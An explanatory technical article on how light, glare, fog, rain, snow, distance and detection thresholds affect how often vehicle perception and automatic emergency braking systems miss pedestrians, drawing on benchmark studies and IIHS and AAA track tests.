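# How weather, light and speed change the chance that a vehicle's perception system misses a pedestrian or another vehicle

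## What it means for a perception system to miss someone

An automated vehicle's perception system consists of sensors and software that turns their measurements into a list of nearby people, vehicles and other objects. Automatic emergency braking, now common in ordinary cars, uses the same kind of list. Other software then plans a path or applies the brakes based on that list, so the vehicle does not respond to a pedestrian who is in the road but not on the list. Engineers call this a miss, or a false negative. How often misses happen depends on light, weather, distance and speed, and also on some choices the engineers make. A published miss rate means little to a reader who does not know those choices.

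### From sensor to brake

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car. A camera records the light from her and her surroundings as a grid of coloured pixels. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a cloud of points, each with a distance. A radar sends out radio waves and gets distance from their echoes in a similar way, but more coarsely. The change in the echoes' frequency also gives the speed at which she and the car are closing. A single camera image, lidar scan or radar scan is called a frame.

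Each frame goes to a detector, now usually a neural network trained on examples in which people marked the road users by hand. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an overview from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists the detector's outputs: a rectangular box in two or three dimensions, a category such as pedestrian or truck, and a confidence score meant to express how likely the category is to be right. The software discards every box whose score is below a fixed confidence threshold. A tracker then links the remaining boxes from successive frames into one moving person, and can bridge a missed frame or two. The planning software uses that track to work out whether the person's path and the car's will cross, and decides whether to brake.

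A perception system can miss a pedestrian at any stage. Too little light may reach the camera, the detector may return no box for her, or the box's confidence score may be too low for the system to keep it. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* that a planner cannot reliably avoid an obstacle missing from its input unless it drives so cautiously that performance suffers.

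### What counts as a miss

Counting misses requires a record of who was actually there. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) describes one such record, in which annotators drew boxes around more than 238,200 people in some 47,300 images from 31 European cities. A matching rule then determines whether a box reported by the system and a box drawn by an annotator belong to the same person. The paper uses the common rule for camera images, which divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together and accepts the match if the result, called intersection over union, exceeds 0.5.

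Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector reports a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 of the 5,000 square pixels they cover together, so the ratio is 0.6 and they match. With a 15-pixel shift, the ratio falls to 0.45. The person then counts as missed and the reported box as a false alarm, even though the detector responded to the right person. Each true box can match only one reported box, and any extra boxes on the same person count as false alarms.

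Evaluations in three dimensions often use the distance between the centres of the boxes instead, and the limit chosen can greatly change a detector's score. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, tested nine detectors on cars in the nuScenes driving dataset. One that used only cameras scored 0.118 out of 1 on the standard benchmark measure when the centre of a box had to lie within half a metre of the car's true centre, and 0.804 on the same data when the limit was four metres. A box that counts as a match can still mislead the car relying on it. Liao and colleagues show two boxes for a truck ahead with identical overlap, one of which puts the truck farther away than it is, which could make the car brake too late.

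With the matching done, the miss rate for a set of frames is

miss rate = missed road users ÷ (missed road users + detected road users).

Many papers report recall instead, which is one minus the miss rate. Benchmarks also leave some people out of the miss rate's denominator. In the "reasonable" test that researchers quote most, Braun and colleagues count only people more than 40 pixels tall and less than 40% hidden. One of their detectors had an averaged miss rate of 8.1% on that test and 33.9% on people between 40% and 80% hidden.

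### Moving the threshold

The data in the table below are invented. Five pedestrians are present, and the detector returns seven candidate boxes, three of them on things that are not people. The last four columns show which candidates remain at each threshold.

| Candidate | Score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | 0.95 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Pedestrian B | 0.81 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
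| Poster of a person | 0.66 | – | kept | kept | kept |
| Pedestrian C | 0.58 | – | kept | kept | kept |
| Reflection in a shop window | 0.42 | – | – | kept | kept |
| Pedestrian D, half behind a van | 0.31 | – | – | kept | kept |
| Tree trunk | 0.17 | – | – | – | kept |
| Pedestrian E | no box | – | – | – | – |
| **Miss rate** | | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| **False alarms** | | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.25 recovers two missed people but adds two false alarms. Lowering it further adds only a third false alarm, the tree. The detector returned nothing for pedestrian E, so no threshold can recover that person.

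Detectors vary greatly in how much their miss rate rises with the score threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from the EuroCity images, all more than 60 pixels tall. ALFNet missed 7.17% of them with no threshold, 34.11% at a threshold of 0.25 and 60.62% at 0.75. Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight, missed 1.20%, 5.63% and 10.80%. The ranking can also change with the threshold, as ALFNet missed fewer pedestrians than CSP with no threshold but more at 0.75. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean the same thing from different detectors, and a miss rate is hard to interpret without its threshold. For comparison, Fraunhofer gives a detection rate above 99% as an example of what safety engineers normally expect.

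Setting the threshold near zero would reduce misses but increase false alarms, which make a car brake for nothing, annoying the passengers and possibly surprising the driver behind. Benchmarks count false alarms per image, which can make them seem rarer than they are. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), a study of person detection on farmland, converts these rates to time. At 7.5 frames a second, 0.1 false alarms per image is roughly one a second, and 0.001 is roughly one every two minutes. A tracker can remove many of these before they trigger the brakes, but a rule that ignores brief detections will also ignore some real people.

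The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on whether a driver is also watching the road. In 2018, Braun and colleagues put acceptable performance for driver assistance at about 90% correct detection with practically no false alarms. The driver is there to deal with the rest. They argue that performance has to be much higher without a driver.

### Why average precision does not give the miss rate

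Most detector papers lead with a score called average precision. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object. To compute the average, an evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, notes precision and recall at each step, and adds up

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ,

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at step n. (Benchmarks differ in how they smooth and sample the curve.) For the invented detector above, each newly found person adds 0.2 to recall, at precisions of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.67, so the average precision is about 0.68.

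A car, however, runs at one threshold, and average precision, which sums over all of them, hides the miss rate at that one. If every score in the table is halved, the order of the candidates and the average precision stay the same, but at a threshold of 0.50 the miss rate jumps from 40% to 100%, because the top score is now 0.475. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) identifies this property, that only the order of the scores affects average precision. A later paper from the same group, *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020), constructs a starker example with two detectors whose average precision is identical. One finds every object, but half its boxes are false. The other raises no false alarms but misses half the objects, so it is more likely to miss a pedestrian. The paper adds that average precision doesn't help in choosing a threshold, since discarding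 boxes can only lower it.

The log-average miss rate, the usual figure in pedestrian detection and the source of the 8.1% and 33.9% above, also describes a range of settings rather than the one used in the car. It is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings, from 0.01 to 1 false alarm per image.

Average precision is still useful for comparing detectors. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports a test of 16 detectors inside a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator. Average precision correlated highly with driving performance, and the nuScenes benchmark's composite score correlated even more highly. Liao and colleagues report a correlation with simulated collision rate of 0.699 for average precision and 0.925 for a safety-oriented score they designed. A correlation of that size can help a developer choose between two detectors,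 but it does not give the probability that the chosen one will miss a pedestrian at the kerb.

### The miss rate under a stated condition

What a safety engineer needs is a conditional probability:

P(miss | condition, distance),

read as "the probability of a miss, given this condition and this distance", with the threshold and the matching rule held fixed. The condition is a named state of the surroundings, such as rain at night. To estimate the probability, one takes all the road users who were present in that condition and within that band of distance, and works out the share that the system missed.

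A miss rate reported without its test conditions depends on the mix of test data as much as on the system. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% on unlit roads at night, its miss rate is 3.8% on a test set with nine daytime pedestrians for every one at night, and 11% on a set split evenly. Both figures are correct, but neither is the miss rate to expect at night. The EuroCity recordings include no heavy rain or snowfall, and Braun and colleagues ran their baseline tests on the daytime images alone, so their headline figures apply only to those conditions.

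A miss rate is conditional on more than weather and light. In the tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, the average miss rate over the eight detectors was 22.47% at a threshold of 0.25. Hiding a joint of the lower body, as a parked car does, raised it by 21.1 percentage points on average, while hiding part of the head raised it by only 4.7. The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from behind, by 6.3 points, which matters because a person crossing the road usually appears side-on. Since no list of such factors can be complete, the practical course is to name those that change the miss rate substantially and to say which ones the figure averages over.

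### Misses that matter

The formula includes distance because some misses are harmless. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) notes that a detector that finds two of the four vehicles in an image has a recall of one half, whichever two it finds. Ceccarelli and Montecchi contrast a car heading straight for the vehicle with one driving away from it at a higher speed, where only the first has to be found. They weighted each object by its distance, how close its path would bring it to the vehicle, and how soon, and then ranked their nine detectors again. Many settings of the weights changed the order, and the detector with the highest average precision lost first place. The margins were small (0.877 against 0.881 in one case), so the weighting mattered mainly for choosing between detectors of nearly equal quality.

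For pedestrians, braking distance gives a natural boundary. Feifel, Franke and colleagues calculated it for a car at 30 km/h in a 2022 workshop paper, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. Braking on a slippery road (a friction coefficient of 0.3) takes 12 metres, and the car covers another 4 metres during 0.4 seconds of processing. Adding 4 metres for the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car and a 2-metre margin gives 22 metres. The boundary is farther away at higher speeds, so the woman 40 metres away may be inside it.

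Feifel and colleagues sorted 2,549 pedestrians in a standard set of test images and found that only 348 were both clearly visible and within 22 metres, so the usual benchmark score mostly reflects people farther away. The team trained 44 detectors on four network designs. The design that ranked second on the usual score ranked last on the 348 nearby pedestrians when the team counted only false alarms unrelated to any real pedestrian. They also looked for the confidence threshold at which each detector missed the fewest of the 348. Seven detectors still missed one person with the threshold as low as 0.01. The other 37 could find everyone, but even the one with the fewest unrelated false alarms produced 0.48 per image, or nearly ten a second for a camera running at 20 frames a second. The nearby group also excludes anyone largely hidden, such as a child stepping out between parked cars, who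 may be the person a detector most needs to find.

### Three terms from safety engineering

Developers can design a system to operate in a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD), which may specify road types, speeds, hours of the day and weather. For pedestrian detection, Fraunhofer suggests similarly limiting the task to people who are 50 to 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden.

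Some conditions will still cause problems within those limits. ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise even though no component has failed, defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Low sun behind the woman at the kerb is a triggering condition if it stops the detector from drawing a box around her and the car drives on.

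A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Conditional miss rates are part of that evidence. A safety case that covers driving at night needs a miss rate measured at night, at the distances where the car must begin to brake and with the threshold the car will use.

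## Darkness, dusk and glare

About 77% of pedestrian deaths on US roads in 2023 happened at night, according to preliminary figures in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a track study by the American motoring association AAA. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. (AEB is automatic emergency braking.) On unlit roads at night, a camera depends almost entirely on the car's headlamps.

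### How a camera loses a pedestrian in the dark

During an exposure, each pixel of a camera collects electrons that arriving photons knock loose. The number varies at random from one exposure to the next, and if the average is N, the typical variation is √N. Engineers call this shot noise. The electronics add a smaller error, the read noise r, which is there however little light arrives. Suppose a pixel on a pedestrian's coat collects P electrons on average and a pixel on the background beside it collects B. How clearly the two differ depends on

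ratio = |B − P| ÷ √(B + P + 2r²).

In an example with invented but plausible values, each pixel has a read noise of 3 electrons. By day, a background pixel collects 10,000 electrons and a coat pixel 6,000, and the ratio of this difference to the total noise is about 32. At night they collect 25 and 15. The coat is still 40% darker than the background, but the ratio has dropped to 1.3. Combining pixels raises the ratio in proportion to the square root of their number, so using 100 pixels from the coat and 100 from the background brings it back up to about 13. This works best for people nearby, who cover many pixels.

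Distance does more harm at night than by day. Sunlight falls equally on a pedestrian 20 metres away and one 40 metres away, but the light from a headlamp spreads out as it travels. A lamp with an intensity of I candela in the pedestrian's direction gives an illuminance, in lux, of

E = I ÷ d²

at a distance of d metres. With 8,000 candela, that is 20 lux at 20 metres, 5 lux at 40 metres and 1.25 lux at 80 metres, against more than 10,000 lux in full daylight. The person at 40 metres also covers only a quarter as many pixels as the person at 20 metres. The total light that the camera collects from her therefore falls to a sixteenth when the distance doubles. In terms of the ratio above, and ignoring read noise, doubling the distance halves the ratio by day and quarters it at night. Low beams make matters worse for the upper body, because they point downwards to spare oncoming drivers and mostly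 light a distant pedestrian's legs.

In low light, a camera can amplify its signal, which also amplifies the noise, or expose for longer. A camera that takes 30 frames a second can't expose for more than about 33 milliseconds, and anything that moves across the image in that time blurs. If the lens has a focal length equivalent to 2,000 pixels, a person half a metre wide covers 50 pixels at 20 metres. If she walks across the road at 1.5 metres a second, she moves less than 5 pixels in a 30-millisecond exposure. That matters little except for her legs, which swing faster. But if the car is turning at 20 degrees a second, the whole scene shifts by about 21 pixels, two-fifths of her width, and her outline blurs into the background.

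A pedestrian's visibility at night also depends on the background. A dark coat is hard to distinguish from trees that the headlamps do not reach, but a street lamp farther along the road can turn the same coat into a clear silhouette. Braun and colleagues report low contrast, loss of colour and motion blur in their night recordings for the EuroCity dataset.

In the dark, a person usually still appears in the image, and the detector may still return a box for her, but with a score below the confidence threshold. Darkness should therefore produce misses rather than false alarms. *MobileOcc* (2025), which introduces a dataset for mobile robots, reports a small check consistent with this. In 300 frames reviewed by hand, recall fell at night while precision stayed high. A threshold chosen in daylight can therefore be too strict after dark. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and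 Dhakal, 2026) reports that a threshold set on clear days to limit misses to 20% let a detector miss 28% to 36% of objects at night.

### Low sun, oncoming headlamps and tunnel exits

Glare is a different problem, because the scene as a whole has plenty of light. Some of the light from a low sun scatters in the windscreen and the lens and spreads over the image as a veil. If the background has brightness B, the pedestrian P and the veil V, the contrast between them is

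contrast = (B − P) ÷ (B + V).

If the background's brightness B is 1,000 and the pedestrian's brightness P is 600, the contrast is 0.4 with no veil and 0.1 when the veil V is 3,000. The veil adds the same amount of light to both, so they still differ by 400, but that is a smaller fraction of the brighter background. A longer exposure helps in the dark, but it doesn't improve this contrast and may overload the sensor.

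Oncoming headlamps at night have the same effect with far less light. If the background is at 10 and the pedestrian at 6, a veil of 30 reduces the contrast to 0.1. A pedestrian crossing between the car and an approaching vehicle is therefore hard to detect even where the car's own headlamps light them, and a wet road adds reflections of the other vehicle's lamps.

The sensor's dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest signals it can record in one exposure, sets another limit. A sensor with a dynamic range of 60 decibels covers a ratio of 1,000 to 1. A scene with the sun just above the road and a pedestrian in the shade of a building can easily exceed that. A short exposure preserves the sky but leaves the pedestrian hard to distinguish from noise. A long exposure saturates the pixels around the sun, so they record the same value whether or not a person is there.

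As a vehicle approaches a tunnel exit, its camera's exposure is still set for the dim interior. The daylight at the mouth of the tunnel therefore appears as a white area, which may hide anyone standing in it until the exposure adapts a few frames later. When the vehicle enters a tunnel, the exposure is still set for daylight, so the interior appears too dark. Many automotive cameras reduce both errors by taking a short and a long exposure in quick succession and merging them, but a person who moves between the two exposures can appear with a double or torn outline.

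Researchers have measured the effects of glare much less than those of darkness. Braun and colleagues tagged the EuroCity images that contain lens flare, so a separate miss rate could be calculated for them, but the usual results divide the images only into day and night. Sun glare was among the conditions in the crashes that led the US road-safety regulator to investigate Tesla's driving software in 2024.

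Dusk and dawn can combine a low sun with fading light. *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver-assistance systems with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles did better in most of the matched situations, but at dawn or dusk, crashes involving them were 5.25 times as likely as crashes of human-driven vehicles. People quote this ratio for twilight, though critics have pointed out that it rests on small numbers. Twilight is a small part of the day and few automated vehicles were on the road, so a few more or fewer crashes would change the ratio considerably. Crash records also rarely show whether the perception system missed anyone, and they include collisions in which another driver hit the automated vehicle. The ratio is therefore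 a reason to measure miss rates at dusk separately, not an estimate of those rates.

### Lidar and radar in the dark

A lidar supplies its own light, so it doesn't need daylight. Sunlight adds noise, so the lidar's range may improve slightly at night and may shrink when the sun shines straight into the receiver. The echo still weakens with distance, and clothing that reflects little infrared light returns less of the pulse. Automotive radar works at wavelengths of a few millimetres, where sunlight has no practical effect.

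*Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (IIHS, 2022) describes a test of eight small SUVs from different manufacturers, model years 2019 to 2022. IIHS ran its standard pedestrian test on a covered track in full darkness, first with high beams and then with low beams. The Volkswagen Taos, which relied on radar alone, did essentially as well as in daylight. The other seven generally dropped from the top rating, "superior", to "advanced" with high beams and "basic" with low beams.

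However, the Taos was also the worst of the eight by day. A radar's coarse picture makes it hard to tell a pedestrian from other objects, and a system that doesn't need light may be equally limited day and night. Adding radar to a camera did not guarantee good results. The two best cars in the dark, a Toyota C-HR and a Ford Bronco Sport, had both sensors, but three others with both did about as well as the two cars that had only cameras. One possible reason is that the software in those three braked only after the camera confirmed a pedestrian, though IIHS did not investigate the cause. Good headlamps did not guarantee better results either. The C-HR beat all the others on low beams even when IIHS tested it with headlamps rated poor.

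### Miss rates by day and by night

The cleanest recent comparison of day and night keeps the cameras, annotation rules and detector the same. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors trained on EuroCity's daytime images, Pedestron and YOLO26x, on the dataset's day and night images. They then trained both further on real night images from EuroCity (4,000 for Pedestron) and repeated the night test. The table gives log-average miss rates in percent.

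| Pedestrians | Pedestron: day | night | night, after night training | YOLO: day | night | night, after night training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 4 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Small | 10 | 17 | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Occluded | 24 | 31 | 22 | 22 | 36 | 28 |
| All | 14 | 20 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 16 |

The detectors miss clearly visible people (the "reasonable" group) about two and a half times as often at night as by day. The relative increase is smaller for people who appear small or are partly hidden, because the detectors already miss many of them by day.

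Training on night images removed about half of the night-time increase in misses for the reasonable group, and all of it for Pedestron when all pedestrians are included. So a good part of the night-time miss rate came from what the networks had learned, not from a lack of information in the images. It is harder to tell how much of the rest is due to darkness itself, because the night images show different people and streets from the day images. At some hours, for instance, crowds are thinner, so fewer people hide one another. Log-average figures also don't give the miss rate at the one threshold a car would use.

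George and colleagues also tried to add night training data by turning 4,266 daytime images into night scenes. Training on images made with their own method lowered Pedestron's miss rate for "reasonable" pedestrians at night from 11% to 9% without any real night images. Using an off-the-shelf image editor instead raised it to 28%, apparently because the editor distorted the pedestrians. A developer who claims to have used synthetic images to train a system for darkness still has to show its miss rate on real night images.

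Older figures look much worse. NightOwls, a 2018 dataset, holds 279,000 night images from seven cities in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, according to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025). *Artificial Dummies for Urban Dataset Augmentation* (2020) tested a standard detector of the time, trained only on daytime images from another dataset, and reported a log-average miss rate of 41.9% on the "reasonable" pedestrians of NightOwls and 50.55% on small ones. These rates are higher partly because the detector is older and partly because the camera, cities and annotation rules changed between training and test. George and colleagues stayed within EuroCity to avoid such changes. The 41.9% is best read as the result of using a daytime detector at night in an unfamiliar place.

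### Crashes with emergency braking

Miss rates on images don't show whether the misses lead to crashes. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS examined nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes of cars from model years 2017 to 2020, comparing vehicles that had pedestrian emergency braking with the same models without it. According to the abstract, the study compared crash rates per insured vehicle year. It also compared each group's pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system cannot affect, which largely cancels out differences in how much people drive.

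IIHS reports that cars with automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it. The lighting was known for nearly 650 of the crashes. Among these, the odds of a pedestrian crash were 32% lower with the system in daylight and 33% lower under artificial lighting at dawn, dusk or night. There was no difference in the dark without street lighting.

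The near-identical results for daylight and lit roads suggest that modest street lighting restores most of the benefit. The result for unlit roads is less certain, because splitting 650 crashes by lighting leaves fewer in each group, and a small benefit could go unnoticed. Speed may also play a part, since unlit roads are often fast and IIHS also found no reduction on roads with limits of 50 mph or more. A crash can also happen when the system detects a person but brakes late or does not brake. Still, a system that reliably detected people on unlit roads should have produced some measurable reduction in crashes there.

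Those cars are now six to nine years old. In 2022, David Aylor, who manages IIHS's active-safety tests, said the better systems were too new to be included in the crash study. IIHS began official night ratings that August. Four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned only a basic score or none, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022).

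### How far newer cars have improved

AAA's tests give the most direct comparison over time. In 2019 it drove four cars at night, at 40 km/h, on low beams and without street lighting, towards an adult dummy crossing the road at walking pace. No car warned or braked in any of the 16 runs. In 2025 it repeated the test five times with a newer version of each model, and the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of the 20 runs. The table shows the day and night results for the 2024 and 2025 cars, and the distance at which the collision warning sounded. The last column shows the results when the night test was repeated with the dummy in the high-visibility shirt and trousers that road workers wear.

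| Car | Avoided by day | Warning by day | Avoided at night | Warning at night | Avoided at night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 17.3–18.4 m | 2 of 5 | 6.9–10.9 m (3 runs) | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 20.0–23.3 m | 5 of 5 | 21.2–23.8 m | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 17.5–20.0 m | 1 of 5 | 9.0–14.5 m (4 runs) | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 of 5 | 23.8–27.1 m | 4 of 5 | 23.9–27.9 m | 5 of 5 |

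In three of the eight night collisions, two with the Accord and one with the Malibu, the car neither warned nor braked. In the other five it reacted too late. A car braking at the limit of its tyres from 40 km/h needs a little over 6 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers while braking force builds. In one run the Accord began to brake 5.9 metres from the dummy and hit it at 17.5 km/h. The warning distances for the Accord and the Malibu suggest that darkness shortened the distance at which they responded, as the physics of headlamps predicts. The Camry reacted at the same distance day and night, so an ordinary production car can cope with this degree of darkness, at least at this speed and on a dry, empty track.

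The Tesla's results show why such tests shouldn't be read as miss rates. By day it warned in all five runs, at 24 metres or more, but it never applied emergency braking. In three runs, the mild deceleration after the driver released the accelerator was enough to avoid the dummy. In the other two, the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h despite having detected it. Five runs per car are also too few to measure a rate precisely, since a car that avoids the dummy in 80% of approaches would still have about a one-in-three chance of avoiding it in all five.

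### Reflective clothing

At night, the Accord responded in three of five runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothes, and in none when it wore high-visibility clothing. High-visibility clothing didn't worsen performance by day, and it improved the Malibu's at night, so we can't draw a general conclusion about its effect.

IIHS found a similar result earlier that year, reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), when it tested three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. The cars approached an adult dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h). The dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. IIHS ran the tests with no crosswalk lighting, with 10 lux, and with the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends.

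Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the reflective strips at any light level. The Honda did not slow for the reflective jacket either, but the Mazda cut its speed by 53% to 62%. The Subaru stopped in time in every run except one, with the strips at 10 lux, when it slowed by more than 80%. The Forester in the 2022 track test, a 2019 model with cameras and no radar, was among the cars whose performance declined in the dark, so Subaru seems to have improved the system considerably since that model.

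Reflective strips on moving joints help human drivers recognise a walking person from the pattern. David Kidd, who led the study, thinks the moving strips probably confounded the braking systems, but IIHS does not know the mechanism. Glare is one possible explanation. The strips return headlamp light so strongly that a camera may record a few bright bars with almost nothing between them, and a network trained on few such images may not classify them as a person. If so, including examples of road workers at night in the training data should help. Whatever the mechanism, a night-time miss rate measured on pedestrians in ordinary clothes is not a reliable estimate of how often a system will miss a road worker or a police officer at the scene of a crash.

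### Whom detectors miss more often in the dark

Darkness appears to raise the miss rate more for children than for adults, but most of the gap between them is there in daylight too. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), a fairness study of eight pedestrian detectors, reports that children's miss rate is higher than adults' by 22.45 percentage points by day and 25.48 at night, and the difference is statistically significant. A child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, so a detector has less to combine when each pixel is noisy. A miss rate for adults at night therefore understates the risk to children by a wide margin.

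It is not safe to assume that every system does worse with dark clothing. With 10 lux on the crosswalk, the Honda in the IIHS test cut its speed by 95% for the dummy in white and by 9% for the dummy in black, as the physics of contrast suggests. With no added light, it did not slow for either. The Mazda did slightly better with white than with black on the unlit track (38% against 30%), but at 20 lux it cut its speed by 32% for white and 84% for black. IIHS does not explain this reversal, though white clothing on a lit crosswalk can blend into a pale background or be overexposed. These figures are averages over a few runs with two cars.

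The same fairness study found a gap of 0.15 percentage points between people with darker and lighter skin by day, and 3.16 points at night. An effect that appears only in low light is physically plausible, because darker skin reflects less of the headlamps' light and a camera with little signal loses the darkest parts of the image first. But skin is a small part of what a camera records of a clothed person, and at night annotators often struggle to judge skin tone from a few dozen noisy pixels. People in street images also differ in clothing, distance and surroundings, any of which could produce or hide a gap of three points. I put more weight on the direction of this result than on its size. A controlled test that changed only the dummy's skin tone, as IIHS did with clothing, could settle this.

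## Rain, fog, snow and dirty sensors

Bad weather interferes with sensing in the air, on the road and on the sensor itself. Droplets and flakes in the air weaken and scatter the signal. A wet road produces spray and reflections. Drops, ice and dirt on a lens or windscreen block part of the view and can stay there long after the weather clears. Fog is the simplest case, because most of its effect happens in the air and follows a short formula.

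### Fog, cameras and lidar

Meteorologists describe fog by its meteorological optical range, which is roughly the distance at which a dark object against the horizon keeps only 5% of its contrast. They speak of fog when this range is below 1,000 metres, though a French road standard uses 400 metres, according to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020). Contrast falls with distance according to Koschmieder's law,

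C(d) = C₀ · exp(−σd),

where C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance, and σ is the extinction coefficient, the rate at which fog removes light from a beam. Since 5% of the contrast remains at the optical range V, σ is about 3 ÷ V.

Two effects produce this law. Fog scatters light out of the path between the pedestrian and the camera, so only a fraction exp(−σd) arrives. It also scatters daylight into that path. If the fog has brightness A, a pedestrian of brightness P appears to the camera with brightness

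P · exp(−σd) + A · (1 − exp(−σd)).

With increasing distance, the pedestrian and the background both approach the brightness of the fog, and the difference between them shrinks.

At an optical range of 50 metres, σ is about 0.06 per metre, so a pedestrian 40 metres away keeps exp(−2.4), or about 9%, of her contrast. By day, a good camera may still record this contrast. In the earlier daytime example, the difference between coat and background was 32 times the camera's noise. If the fog is as bright as the background, the ratio falls to about 2.6, which is still twice the ratio in the night-time example. But the pedestrian is so faint in the image that a detector trained in clear weather may score her below its threshold.

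Fog is much worse at night. Headlamp light has to cross the fog twice, once to reach the pedestrian and once to return, so the returning light falls to exp(−2σd) of its clear-air level, where σ is the fog's extinction coefficient and d is the distance to the pedestrian. At 40 metres, under 1% is left. Droplets just ahead of the car also scatter headlamp light straight back into the camera, and high beams add to this glare.

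A lidar pulse makes the same double crossing. At a distance R its echo falls to

exp(−2σR)

of the clear-air value, which at 40 metres in this fog is exp(−4.8), or 0.8%. Fog weakens the near-infrared light of most automotive lidars about as much as visible light, because many of its droplets are larger than either wavelength.

A stronger laser extends a lidar's range much less in fog than in clear air. Suppose a lidar can just detect a pedestrian at 100 metres in clear air, and the echo weakens with the square of the distance. In this fog, its range shrinks to about 24 metres. Quadrupling the laser's power would double the clear-air range to 200 metres, but would extend the range in fog only to about 31 metres. Droplets near the sensor also reflect part of each pulse back. The lidar may record those echoes as points in empty air and miss the weaker echo from the person behind them.

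### Radar in fog and rain

Fog scatters very little of an automotive radar's signal because the droplets are much smaller than the radar's wavelength, which is 3.9 millimetres at 77 gigahertz. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports an average droplet diameter of 2 or 6 micrometres, depending on the type of fog, in the fog chamber of the French public research centre Cerema in Clermont-Ferrand. The wavelength is at least 600 times as long. Heavy rain does weaken the signal, because raindrops measure from about half a millimetre to several millimetres, which is close to the wavelength.

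*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) lists standard formulas and constants for these losses. The table below shows how much of the clear-air signal returns from a pedestrian 40 metres away, counting only losses in the air. It uses the paper's constants for rain and for radar in fog, and the two-way formula above for lidar in fog.

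| Weather | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, 16 mm per hour | 88% | 86% |
| Rain, 98 mm per hour | 65% | 57% |
| Fog, optical range 50 m | under 1% | 97% |
| Fog, optical range 20 m | under 0.001% | 88% |

Rain in the air therefore weakens the two sensors' signals by about the same amount. The radar's 43% loss in the heaviest rain shortens its detection range by only about 13%, because a radar echo from a small target weakens with the fourth power of distance.

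Radar can perform almost as well in fog as in clear air but still miss many pedestrians in both, because its main limits have little to do with weather. A pedestrian reflects far less of the signal than a car does and may produce only a few points, or none. *RADE-Net* (2026), which presents a radar-only detector, reports low performance for pedestrians and bicycles in all weather. The paper attributes this to their weak echoes, false patterns that larger objects nearby create in the radar image, and a shortage of training examples. Rain adds some clutter, because drops close to the sensor return echoes that the software must separate from real objects.

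### Rain and snow in the air and on the road

A falling raindrop leaves a streak in a camera image. With the 2,000-pixel focal length used earlier and a 10-millisecond exposure, a drop 2 millimetres wide, falling at 6 metres a second 2 metres from the camera, leaves a streak about 2 pixels wide and 60 long. The streak is faint because water is transparent and the drop spends little time in front of any one pixel. Snowflakes are larger, slower and opaque, so they hide more. In ordinary rain, streaks probably cause fewer misses than the dark sky and the water on the windscreen.

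Lidar has more trouble with particles close to the sensor, because each pulse that hits one returns a point where there is no object. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists these false points, weaker echoes and sparser points as the main ways that weather corrupts lidar data. Of these, sparser points cause the misses. A pedestrian who returns 40 points in clear air might return 15 in heavy snow, and a detector trained on pedestrians with 40 points may not recognise her.

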